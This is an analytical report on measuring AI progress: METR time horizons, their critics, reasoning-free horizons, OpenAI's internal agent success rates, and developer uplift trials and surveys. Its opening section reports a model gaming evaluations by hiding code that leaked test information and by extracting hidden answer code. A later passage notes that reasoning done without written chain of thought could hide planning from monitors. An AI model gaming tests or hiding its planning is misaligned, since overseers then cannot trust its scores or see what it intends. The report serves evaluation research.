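A model can also pass a long task without doing the work. METR counts it as cheating when a model raises its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same type of scaffold. In some runs, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests it would face. On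 another task, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

GPT-5.6 Sol's measured horizon was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how the scoring rule treated these runs. The highest figure is about 25 times the lowest, which equals more than 16 months of progress if horizons double every 3.6 months.

Suppose, for example, that a model attempts a long task six times, succeeding honestly once, failing honestly once, and cheating four times. Its success rate is 17% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if METR drops the cheating runs, and 83% if cheating counts as success. A few long tasks like this one can move the crossing point a long way, because so few other long tasks constrain the curve.

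None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure gives only a lower bound on what the model can do honestly, even if reviewers catch every case, because the model might have solved some of those tasks if it had been unable to cheat. Dropping the runs with cheating assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the others, which is doubtful if it tends to cheat when it is stuck. Counting cheating as success treats finding a bug the same as finishing the work. The resulting score may interest somebody worried about hacking, but it is a poor guide to whether the model could carry out a long research project.

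METR believes that the prompts in a scaffold can influence how often a model cheats, so the test itself may cause some of the cheating. METR has also tried to make cheating harder by modifying or removing some tasks for TH1.1 that had been easy to exploit.

### The November 2026 update

METR released a new suite, TH2, on 20 November 2026. It adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models for abilities that could accelerate AI research. In the rest of the title, they describe these abilities as "getting harder to measure".

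*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing coverage by The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. It also reports that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or about 110 days. That doubling time is longer than METR's January figure for models since 2024 and shorter than its figure for models since 2023, so it is consistent with the fast progress of the last two years but doesn't show a further acceleration.

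A work week is at the high end of what one informed forecaster expected. In January, Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one in five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. The long-run trend would have given somewhat less than 20 hours. By March, after the estimate for Opus 4.6, she considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. Her forecast is only roughly comparable to the new figure because it was for results on the older tasks. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 was also already longer than a work week, so we can't tell from the old and new figures exactly how much models improved between February and November.

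Longer tasks should help with saturation, since they again give METR problems that models fail. But they make the human times harder to check. According to Faisal, most of the times in the new suite are estimates, as they were for the long tasks in TH1.1. If estimators consistently misjudge week-long projects by a factor of two, a headline figure of one week could really be half a week or two weeks.

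### Tasks that need judgment

The automatic scoring in METR's older suites favours tasks with checkable answers, which are also the easiest for AI companies to train models on. If a program can check whether each attempt succeeded, companies can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successes. This has produced large gains in coding and math. Reinforcement learning is harder to use when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as when a researcher chooses what to study next. If progress on checkable tasks doesn't carry over to such choices, a model could have a time horizon of a month and still be unable to run a research programme.

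METR's November update therefore includes a few tasks that depend on judgment. In one of them, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Faisal also reports that none was good enough for METR to use, but says that Claude Opus 5.5 was graded "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar".

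Both accounts can be true, because a design could be just acceptable by METR's grading standard and still not be one its researchers would spend time running. METR had no use for any of the designs, which is evidence that models can't yet replace its researchers at this work. The rise in grades suggests that models are getting better at it, but two grades a year apart are too few to estimate how fast.

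In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had already used a test of this type in September, during a ten-business-day examination of Opus 5.5 before its release (METR, 2026). One of the five tests was Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a collection of arguments with ratings of their quality. Another was a version of the contest to train a small language model quickly, which is scored by time. Using both tests lets METR compare progress on the two types of work in the same model.

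Results on judgment tasks are hard to turn into a time horizon because there are few of them, the scores depend on particular people's opinions, and the time a human takes may be a poor measure of difficulty. An experienced researcher might come up with a good idea for an experiment in five minutes, while a novice might never do so. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are much harder to study and especially to quantify. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist often sceptical of claims about AI progress, welcomed the move toward more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them.

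### Objections to the measure

The harshest critics think the time horizon is almost no help in predicting whether AI will soon replace skilled workers or become dangerous. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are unrealistic, which METR concedes at length in its paper. A program scores every task, so there is little room for open-ended work or value judgments. No task involves other autonomous agents, whom the model might have to persuade or outwit. Few tasks require the model to use a limited resource efficiently, and few penalize mistakes severely.

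The last of these matters a great deal for threats, because someone breaking into a real network may get caught after one careless step, while a model in METR's tests can usually make an error, notice it and carry on. A model's horizon could therefore be much shorter on attacks where one mistake can end the attempt than on METR's tasks.

METR accepts most of this. In 2025 it found that agents did worse on messier tasks. It says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs, or even do eight hours of an experienced professional's normal work. It compares the model to a new hire or a freelance contractor who has never seen the project. It has also found that horizons are growing exponentially in other fields, but their lengths differ, and it expects the horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. So the work-week figure can't simply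 be applied to biology or to running a company.

Witkin also objects that METR bases its results on a very small and biased sample of its peers, and he thinks METR has been less open about this than about the unrealistic tasks. METR now describes its contractors, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities, so they are hardly typical programmers. A different group might have been slower or faster. If the difference was about the same for short and long tasks, it matters less for forecasting the rate of progress than for judging how close today's models are to a threshold.

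Marcus has a more basic complaint. He praises the care that went into the tasks and the technical paper, but he thinks the whole exercise wrongly assumes that the time a person needs is a good measure of how hard a problem is for a machine. A person would need weeks to search ten million words for one sentence, for example, but a computer can do it almost instantly. METR excludes tasks like that because people could split them up and work in parallel. For the tasks it includes, METR can point to the strong relationship between human time and model success. But that evidence covers only the kinds of task METR has tried, and the judgment tasks suggest that the relationship may not hold for others.

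Marcus also finds it strange to rate a model by tasks it gets right only half the time. Most employers would have no use for a worker who failed that often. The 80% horizon is stricter and much shorter. Naam puts it at 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's chart. But METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at very similar rates, so a forecaster who uses the 80% horizon starts from a shorter task length but gets roughly the same doubling time. An attacker who can keep trying may not need a model that succeeds even half the time.

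Fox notes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that one of the paper's authors has defended its central findings against critics. The criticisms do less to weaken the finding that models complete much longer checkable software tasks than they did two years ago, because the intervals for GPT-4 (a few minutes) and Opus 4.6 (several hours) are wide but don't overlap. They do far more to weaken any claim that a particular model has a horizon of exactly 40 hours, or could do a week of somebody's actual job. At OpenAI, for example, agents complete an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026).

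## Short studies that check what task length means for real work

A forecaster who starts from METR's figure of a work week will expect dangerous systems much sooner than one who starts from OpenAI's 46% on tasks of two to four hours. Several small studies help explain the difference between the two figures. Each varies one condition of the measurement, such as the software around the model, who judges the output, or the kind of project, to see how much the result changes.

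### What the model has to work with

In February 2026, METR's Nikola Jurkovic measured time horizons with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. Many programmers use these products, but METR usually runs models in its own scaffolds. If the products get much more out of a model, METR's published horizons are too low. This check takes little work because the tasks, human times and scoring already exist. Its weakness is that a general-purpose product may still get less out of a model than a scaffold built for one kind of job.

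Ryan Greenblatt built a scaffold of that second kind because Claude Opus 4.5 kept skipping parts of long assignments. He thinks better scaffolds might make a moderately big difference on METR's tasks, but that models mostly fail the remaining ones because they aren't capable enough. He expects scaffolds to matter most when a task would fill at least a third of the text a model can process at once.

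Written reasoning makes a much bigger difference. Frontier models normally reason in writing before they answer, and METR's horizon includes the benefit of doing so. *Think Fast*, a June 2026 paper, measured the horizon without written reasoning. This matters for safety because developers look for dangerous plans partly by reading a model's reasoning, and a model that can solve long problems without writing out its reasoning could do more planning that developers can't see.

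The paper's median forecast was that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September 2026, the researchers ran GPT-6 Astra on the same tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* ("CoT" stands for chain of thought) puts the model's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The paper's estimate for an earlier model, GPT-5.5, was 3 minutes.

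The researchers used 37 benchmarks, 31 of which need only a very short answer. They told Astra to answer immediately and stop, and checked that it had produced no hidden reasoning. But Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, which left too few failures to determine the curve precisely. The curve fitted to the short-answer tasks crossed 50% success at a task length of 2.5 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 minutes to beyond the range of the tasks.

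To get a usable estimate, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks, with problems that would take people 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail every question. This cut the horizon to about 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. One reader objected that the fitted curve didn't predict these failures, so the assumption needed other support. The reply was that when Astra can't reason in writing, it does badly even on some short puzzles such as sudoku, so nobody should expect it to solve problems that take people days. With 1 to 20 imaginary benchmarks, the median estimate ranged from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours.

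Another approach, dropping the benchmarks on which Astra's performance hardly varied, gives 9 minutes. This is probably too low because it leaves out the tasks Astra does best. Since all of these estimates are above 7 minutes, the horizon has probably passed the level forecast for 2028 more than a year early.

Astra clearly improved on GPT-5.5, but the size of the improvement is harder to establish. Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, and the score on competition math rose from 39% to 77%. Its median horizon is only 2 to 3 minutes on the 16 benchmarks that each support a separate estimate, but this again leaves out the ones it saturated. Astra also had a different prompt from the earlier models.

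Changing the prompt can still raise a model's score when written reasoning is banned. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt raised Astra's score on competition math by about 12 points, although the numbers contain no information about the problems. One model can therefore have a horizon of days with tools and written reasoning, around 20 minutes without them, and something in between under other conditions. Forecasters have to choose the conditions that match the danger they are worried about, such as every tool available for a cyberattack or no written reasoning for hidden planning.

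### Who judges the result

In METR's older suites, a program checks whether the model has succeeded, but at work another person usually does. In March 2026, METR looked at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents change code to fix real problems from open-source software projects, and automatic tests check whether the fixes work. METR had maintainers, the people who decide what goes into such projects, review changes that recent agents had written and that had passed the tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of these changes.

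If an agent passes the tests on 80% of problems, a maintainer would then accept its work on only about 40%. The effect on a time horizon can be larger. The invented model from the previous section had a 50% horizon of 32 minutes. If reviewers rejected half of its passing work at every task length, the task length at which it succeeds 40% of the time would fall from 43 minutes to 12. It would no longer have a 50% horizon, because even on the shortest tasks its success rate couldn't rise above one half. Real reviewers would probably reject less of the very short work, but the example shows how much the time horizon depends on the definition of success.

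METR qualified its finding, saying that scores mislead about usefulness "without more elicitation or human feedback". A new programmer whose change is turned down normally gets comments and tries again, and an agent that could do the same might get much more of its work accepted. Maintainers also turn down plenty of code written by people, so the figure of one half doesn't measure how far agents fall short of a perfect programmer. The study covers only repairs to existing open-source projects, where maintainers may care more about style and upkeep than an attacker or a researcher running a one-off experiment would.

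Research is harder to judge than code. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published, so the agents could not have learned the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but those researchers rejected both results. This is about as close as a short study can get to the real standard for research, because the judges had worked on the same questions. However, two cases are too few to estimate a success rate. The judges may also have been hard on approaches that differed from their own. Using reviewers who didn't know which work came from an agent would reduce this problem.

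Models also did poorly on METR's own tasks that need judgment, which fits this finding. In both cases the agents could do the technical work, but people objected to the choices behind it.

### Projects that would take months

A few long projects suggest the opposite. Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt two card games, *Slay the Spire* and *Balatro*, for METR's Jurkovic as programs that run in a text terminal. Projects like these are far larger than most benchmark tasks, and a single researcher can run one in a short time. But fitting a curve to the results would require a set of tasks of different lengths. An existing game is also an unusually complete specification, since the model doesn't have to decide what to build.

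In more ambitious trials, Greenblatt gave agents two very large software projects with little supervision, and judged that they completed 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. In one, the agents' program came close to or beat a moderately complex commercial program in some respects, but it had bugs and lacked some features. In the other, he expected the result to be impressive but mostly worse than the best free alternative. The code was low quality in both. He spent one to two hours writing instructions, much of which he could reuse, and had to remind the agents to keep going and to clean up after themselves.

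He also tested the agents on an AI research task, which was to improve something that experts had already optimised well. They made as much progress as a strong human professional would make in between a few days and a little over a week. They were poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue, and spent most of their time on small adjustments.

Greenblatt's explanation is that an agent can write its own tests for a software project and keep working until the program passes them. It makes plenty of mistakes, but the tests expose them and it can try again. In research, a bad choice of experiment may waste days of computing time, and no test will reveal that a better idea was available. For software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas, he tentatively put the 50% horizon in March 2026 somewhere between a month and several years. That is around 20 times the horizon on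 METR's tasks, whereas he had expected it to be four times.

A reader questioned whether such projects are really long. Someone rebuilding a program from a working original can fix one failing test at a time, so a large team could finish the job even if each member stayed for only a few days and knew little about the rest of the project. The reader proposed measuring a project's length by the shortest stay per member that would still let such a team succeed, and suspected that Greenblatt's projects would then be only a few days or a week long.

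Greenblatt thought this was reasonably likely. But he pointed out that a one-week horizon on the reader's measure would mean much more than a one-week horizon on METR's. An AI company can run thousands of agents at once, so it could then complete any project, however large, that it can split into week-long pieces.

The exchange affects forecasts for particular threats, such as cyberattacks. The reader thought the search for software vulnerabilities is also easy to divide among people, who can look in different places and follow up whatever seems promising. If so, METR's horizon could understate what agents can do at this stage of an attack. We could still infer little from it about stages where one mistake exposes the attacker.

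The main weakness of these trials is that Greenblatt chose, ran and judged the projects himself, and didn't publish exactly what they were. He also had to estimate that the projects would have taken people 3 to 12 months, because no person did them.

### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies have far more evidence than any outside researcher about how well agents do real work, because their staff use agents all day. In September 2026, OpenAI published monthly success rates for the tasks its researchers had given to coding agents during their normal work. An AI classifier judged from the sessions whether the agent had done what the researcher wanted, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need.

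The November update gives these rates for March and October:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The type of work matters as much as its length. OpenAI reports that agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those launching them, and 25% of those writing code for the systems that serve its models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives figures for broader categories from August to October, including 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. A single time horizon for "AI research" averages over all of these, but a company that wants to automate the whole process will be limited by the tasks agents do least well.

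According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), OpenAI warned that part of the rise since March may come from changes in which tasks its researchers delegate, rather than from better models. Such changes could bias the figures either way. The success rate would rise if researchers learned what agents are good at and delegated more of that work, but it would fall if they came to trust agents with harder work of the same estimated length. A benchmark avoids this problem by keeping its tasks fixed.

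Google released a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model, but for a single period, so it can't show a trend.

### Naam's comparison

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam calculates from these figures that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and 9 minutes long at Google.

For the benchmark side, he uses a rule of thumb that links METR's horizon to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Among the models METR has measured, the 80% horizon doubles with about every five-point rise in the index. For newer models, the rule gives horizons of roughly nine hours, which is 33 times OpenAI's figure, and roughly six hours, which is 41 times Google's.

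OpenAI's two October percentages allow a rough check. Suppose the two groups of tasks typically take a person 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their ranges. A curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through both points, crosses 50% at 2.2 hours and 80% at about 16 minutes. The agreement with Naam is partly luck, because he raised his figure to allow for problems in the data. But the calculation shows that an 80% horizon of minutes is compatible with 46% success on tasks of several hours. Success at OpenAI falls slowly as tasks get longer, so the curve reaches 80% only for very short tasks.

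The same slow decline makes the 80% figure sensitive to small changes in success rates. If agents had succeeded at 33% of the longer tasks instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes instead of 16, while the 50% horizon would hardly change. Naam's estimate should be steadier than this version, which uses only two data points, because OpenAI published results for several ranges of task length.

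### What could explain the gap

Some of OpenAI's tasks may be impossible because the request is vague, nobody could do what it asks, or the agent's tools break. METR tries to remove such tasks from its suite, but real work at OpenAI may include them. If a tenth of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon on the rest would be about 26 minutes in the rough calculation instead of 16. If a fifth were impossible, it would be 44 minutes. That correction is large, but it accounts for less than a factor of three, and Naam has already allowed for it in his 16 minutes.

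A bigger correction may come from whose working times are used to measure task length. METR's contractors are new to each project, and Naam accepts that an expert in the field might be as much as ten times faster. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes could then take one of METR's contractors up to 160 minutes. If experts are the full ten times faster, the gap shrinks to a factor of about 3 at OpenAI and 4 at Google.

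The correction may not apply in full, because ten is the top of the range and the right figure probably varies with the task. OpenAI describes its times only as estimates of what "a human" would need, which could mean an experienced colleague or an ordinary programmer. If the classifier's estimates are for an ordinary programmer, the two scales already match and should need almost no correction. OpenAI could settle this cheaply by timing its own researchers and some outside contractors on a few dozen of the tasks.

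The benchmark figures are also partly extrapolated. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam uses is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. His six- and nine-hour figures assume that the link with Epoch AI's index still holds for stronger models. The table shows how the gap changes under each of these assumptions separately.

| Assumption | Gap at OpenAI | Gap at Google |
|---|---|---|
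| Naam's comparison | 33 times | 41 times |
| Experts are 3 times as fast as METR's contractors | 11 times | 14 times |
| Experts are 10 times as fast | 3.3 times | 4.1 times |
| METR's measured four hours replaces the extrapolation | 15 times | 27 times |

The last row probably makes the gap look too small, because Mythos Preview is older than the models OpenAI's staff were using by October.

The rest of the difference depends on how people count success. The choice of an 80% success rate matters because raising the required rate shortens the time horizon of OpenAI's agents much more than that of METR's. In the rough calculation, going from 50% to 80% cuts the horizon of OpenAI's agents about eightfold. At 50%, the horizon is 2.2 hours at OpenAI and 40 hours on METR's new suite, a gap of about 18-fold instead of 33-fold. An automated researcher whose mistakes are easy to catch could be useful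 at a 50% success rate.

In OpenAI's September data, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The November figures are for work that agents finish on their own, which makes them fairer to compare with METR's, because METR's agents get no help. But METR writes complete instructions in advance, while an OpenAI researcher may give a one-line request and expect to fill in the details later. A count of interventions will therefore include ordinary conversation as well as rescues of agents that would otherwise have failed.

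In September, OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 46 of 100 clear cases succeeded and another 20 were unclear, the true success rate would be between 38%, if all 20 failed, and 55%, if all 20 succeeded. The unclear tasks may be more likely to have failed, since TechRadar reports that, according to OpenAI's staff, work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of correcting.

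The maintainers' verdicts suggest that automatic scoring inflates METR's benchmark figures. This part of the gap is a real difference between passing a test and doing a job, not an error in Naam's comparison. Lee lists other differences of this kind, including goals that change halfway through and colleagues who disagree about whether the work is good.

Different ways of measuring probably explain much of the 33-fold gap, and the real gap is probably somewhere between 3 and 15 times. The lower end is close to what Greenblatt guessed in March, before OpenAI had published anything, which was that time horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies were two or three times shorter than on METR's suite.

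### Whether the gap is growing

If horizons double every 3.6 months, a constant 33-fold gap delays a milestone by about 18 months, and a 3-fold gap delays it by about 6. A growing gap would matter much more, and Naam argues from the data that the gap is growing. Between June and October, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly than METR's trend. In March, however, Greenblatt saw no sign that the gap was growing rapidly.

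Applying the rough calculation to OpenAI's March figures supports both sides. The 80% horizon rose from about 13 minutes in March to about 16 in October, which would mean a doubling time of more than a year and a half. But the 50% horizon rose from about 51 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months, which is somewhat slower than the benchmark trend. Agents at OpenAI have improved much more at finishing long tasks some of the time than at finishing short ones reliably.

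If that pattern is real, the answer depends on which success rate each danger requires. A company can't replace its researchers with agents that fail one short task in five unless something else catches the failures. Naam's slower trend may therefore be the better guide for that milestone. The faster 50% trend matters more for an attacker who can keep trying.

But changes in what researchers delegate could produce the same pattern without any change in reliability. If researchers now do the easy short tasks in passing, or bundle them into longer requests, the short tasks they still hand over separately will tend to be the awkward ones. OpenAI could check this by keeping a few hundred tasks from March and giving them to each new model.

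## Measuring how much faster people work with AI

An agent that fails one short task in five may still save its user a lot of time, or it may slow the user down if they have to find and fix the failures. Researchers can't tell which from success rates alone, so they also measure uplift directly by comparing what people get done with and without AI. Many of these studies look at programmers and AI researchers, because these people build the next generation of models.

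Comparing people who use AI with people who don't is a poor way to measure uplift, because the two groups may differ in skill and people tend to use AI where they expect it to help. A randomised trial avoids both problems by assigning AI use at random.

### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran with 16 experienced programmers. Each listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, on an open-source project they already worked on. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on it. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tool or none; otherwise, they couldn't use generative AI. They submitted the finished work for the project's normal review, made any changes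 the reviewer wanted, and reported how long it had all taken.

METR then calculated the effect of AI as:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

It matters that the developers defined the tasks before the coin flip. Earlier field studies counted lines of code or submitted changes, and AI can raise those counts without more work getting done, for example if people write longer code or split one job into several pieces.

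The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Although the tasks were assigned at random, those with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and took 34% longer in the raw data. After adjusting for difficulty, METR found that allowing AI made tasks take 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

Almost everyone had expected AI to speed up the work instead. The developers forecast that it would cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts predicted 38%. The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take were reasonably good, but they misjudged how much AI helped.

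Several things probably contributed to the slowdown. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. The projects averaged over a million lines of code. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Becker and colleagues warned that AI might well speed people up on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

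The 19% figure is out of date because it applies to tools used from February to June 2025, mainly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The gap of 39 percentage points between what developers believed and what METR measured is still relevant because many cheaper studies rely on people's beliefs.

### The February 2026 follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In an update on 24 February, METR (2026) estimated that AI had cut the returning developers' time by 18%, which means they worked about 1.22 times as fast. The confidence interval ran from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new developers, the estimate was a 4% cut, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, even though the developers contributed more than 800 tasks.

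METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than measured, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting anything that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without, because it might be randomly assigned to be done without AI.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on eight of them and 75% on the other two. This cuts the total from 20 hours to 15.4, a saving of 23%. If the developer withholds the two tasks on which AI helps most, the trial will measure a saving of only 10%. The coin flip can't correct this, because it only makes the comparison fair for the tasks that developers submit.

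Two other problems affected the results. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the longest ones, the remaining tasks would make working without AI look faster than it was. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken, because they did other work while they waited. That could bias the estimate in either direction, depending on how they counted the waiting time.

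METR had also changed the trial in ways that make the two results hard to compare. It cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. The new developers came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones. METR believes, partly from interviews, that AI was helping developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier. But it considers the trial very weak evidence of how much more, and its *Progress Report* (2026) calls the method "now unreliable".

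METR could repair the design in several ways, but each has a drawback. It could run shorter, more intensive trials and pay more, which should persuade more people to accept the condition without AI. It could choose the tasks itself, so that nobody could withhold any. But tasks chosen by researchers tend to be tidier than real work, and earlier experiments with artificial coding tasks found time savings of 21% and 56%, whereas METR found a slowdown. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all of their tasks or none. People who dislike working without AI would then be even less likely to sign up, and METR would need more participants to detect the same effect.

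### Faster tasks and faster projects

Even a perfect trial of coding tasks wouldn't tell us how much faster a whole project gets done. Suppose coding takes half of a ten-hour day, and AI makes it five times faster. The five hours of coding shrink to one, but the other five hours stay the same, so the day's work takes six hours instead of ten. The whole is 1.67 times faster. In general:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ g)

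Here, s is the share of time that coding used to take, and g is how many times faster coding has become. If s is one half, the overall speed-up cannot exceed two, even if coding becomes instantaneous.

The usual reply is that people don't keep doing the same tasks. When one kind of work becomes cheap, they do more of it. In May, METR (2026) gave an example in which an engineer writes documents and "pull requests", which are proposed changes to a program's code. A document takes an hour with or without AI. A pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The engineer needs both, and METR measures the value of the work as the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests. In a ten-hour day, the best choices are:

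| | Documents | Pull requests | Time without AI | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day planned without AI | 5 | 1 | 10 hours | 6 hours |
| Day planned with AI | 5 | 5 | 30 hours | 10 hours |

The engineer is 1.67 times as fast on the old mix of tasks, as in the simple calculation, and three times as fast on the new mix. But the day's work is worth only 2.24 times as much, because the fifth pull request adds less value than the first. Asking how long today's work would have taken without AI gives the threefold figure, which overstates the engineer's gain.

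Time saved can greatly overstate the value of AI when people take on tasks only because AI has made them quick. METR calls these "Cadillac tasks". For example, a researcher might have an agent build an attractive interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand but hardly matters to the project.

*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) models this choice of tasks and derives the same result, that the gain in value lies between the speed-up on old tasks and the speed-up on new ones. This assumes that people know where AI helps them and choose their tasks accordingly, which METR's 2025 trial gives reason to doubt. If developers move their time toward tasks on which AI actually slows them down, the gain in value can be smaller than even the simple calculation suggests.

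### Estimating time saved from transcripts

Because trials have become difficult, METR has tried using records that people produce anyway. In a note of 17 February, METR (2026) analysed 5,305 transcripts from January, in which seven of its technical staff worked with Anthropic's Claude Code. A language model read a summary of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts without AI. METR then estimated how long the person worked by counting the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message. If the model's estimate for a day was ten hours and the person was active in twelve of these periods, or two hours, the time saving would be fivefold.

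The results ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold, depending on the person. METR treats them as a rough upper bound on uplift because most of the likely errors push the figure up:

- The transcripts include Cadillac tasks. In a sample of eight pull requests from one person, about 47% of the estimated working time was for things that person wouldn't have done without AI.
- People specialise, so they would probably have finished their own tasks faster than a typical experienced engineer.
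- The language model usually gave longer times than people did when METR compared its estimates with 34 human ones. It also tends to assume that an agent succeeded if the user leaves without complaining.
- The transcripts leave out the work people did without AI.

METR's method of measuring working time could add to the overestimate, because someone who spends twenty minutes reading an agent's code without typing will appear to have spent no time on it.

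The missing work makes a large difference to the total. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours a day with Claude Code, with a fourfold time saving, and four hours in meetings. That day's work would have taken 20 hours without AI, so the overall saving is 2.5-fold. This figure is the speed-up on the new mix of tasks. If the researcher had also spent half of each day coding before AI, the speed-up on the old mix would be only 1.6-fold.

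The person with the highest time saving in METR's analysis ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one at a time. Running agents in parallel may therefore save people time, and METR's trial missed some of that saving because it had developers report their time task by task. But seven people are too few to separate the effect of parallel agents from that of the person or the kind of work.

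Epoch AI applied a similar method to the public code of OpenAI's Codex, so outsiders can repeat the analysis without private transcripts. Language models estimated how long the work of 41 main contributors would have taken without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the days with contributions contained more than 24 hours' worth of work, up from 2% a year earlier. No engineer could do that much unaided in a day, so if the estimates are right, AI must have saved time on those days. Epoch AI also treats its figures as an upper bound, since engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

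### Asking people

Surveys take even fewer resources. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked separately about speed and value. One question about value was how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, their team would need to hire to replace them. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. METR's model predicts a larger gain in speed than in value if people spend some of their time on work that AI has made faster to do.

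The survey figures are probably too high. Developers in the 2025 trial believed AI made them work 1.25 times as fast, but they worked 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by about half. If the people surveyed made the same proportional error, a reported gain of 2 times would really be about 1.3 times. This correction is very rough because both the tools and the questions have changed.

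Other evidence also suggests overestimation. METR examined seven people who gave answers of tenfold or more to at least two of the questions about value. It could check the public output of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have learned from the earlier trial to be cautious, perhaps too cautious, or their work may be different.

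Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR recommends that AI companies run similar surveys but ask managers or productivity researchers how much staff gain from AI, since they may judge this more accurately than the staff do.

The change over time is more useful than any single estimate, provided people exaggerate by about the same amount each year. Respondents put their gain in value at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times in March 2027. But they gave all three figures in the same survey, so the first relies on memory. METR would learn more by asking the same people again next year.

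### The argument from merged code

Kwa (2026) tried to avoid self-reports by starting from a count. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. ("Merged" code is code that has become part of the shared program.) Kwa assumed that research output depends on code and on everything else researchers do, such as thinking, writing and planning experiments, according to a standard economic formula called Cobb-Douglas:

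output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

If β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, and the amount of code they produce rises by a factor of M while their other work stays the same, their output rises by a factor of M^β. For example, if they spent half their time coding and now produce eight times as much code, the uplift is √8, or about 2.83. This covers only a researcher's output; how fast a whole laboratory advances also depends on its computing power.

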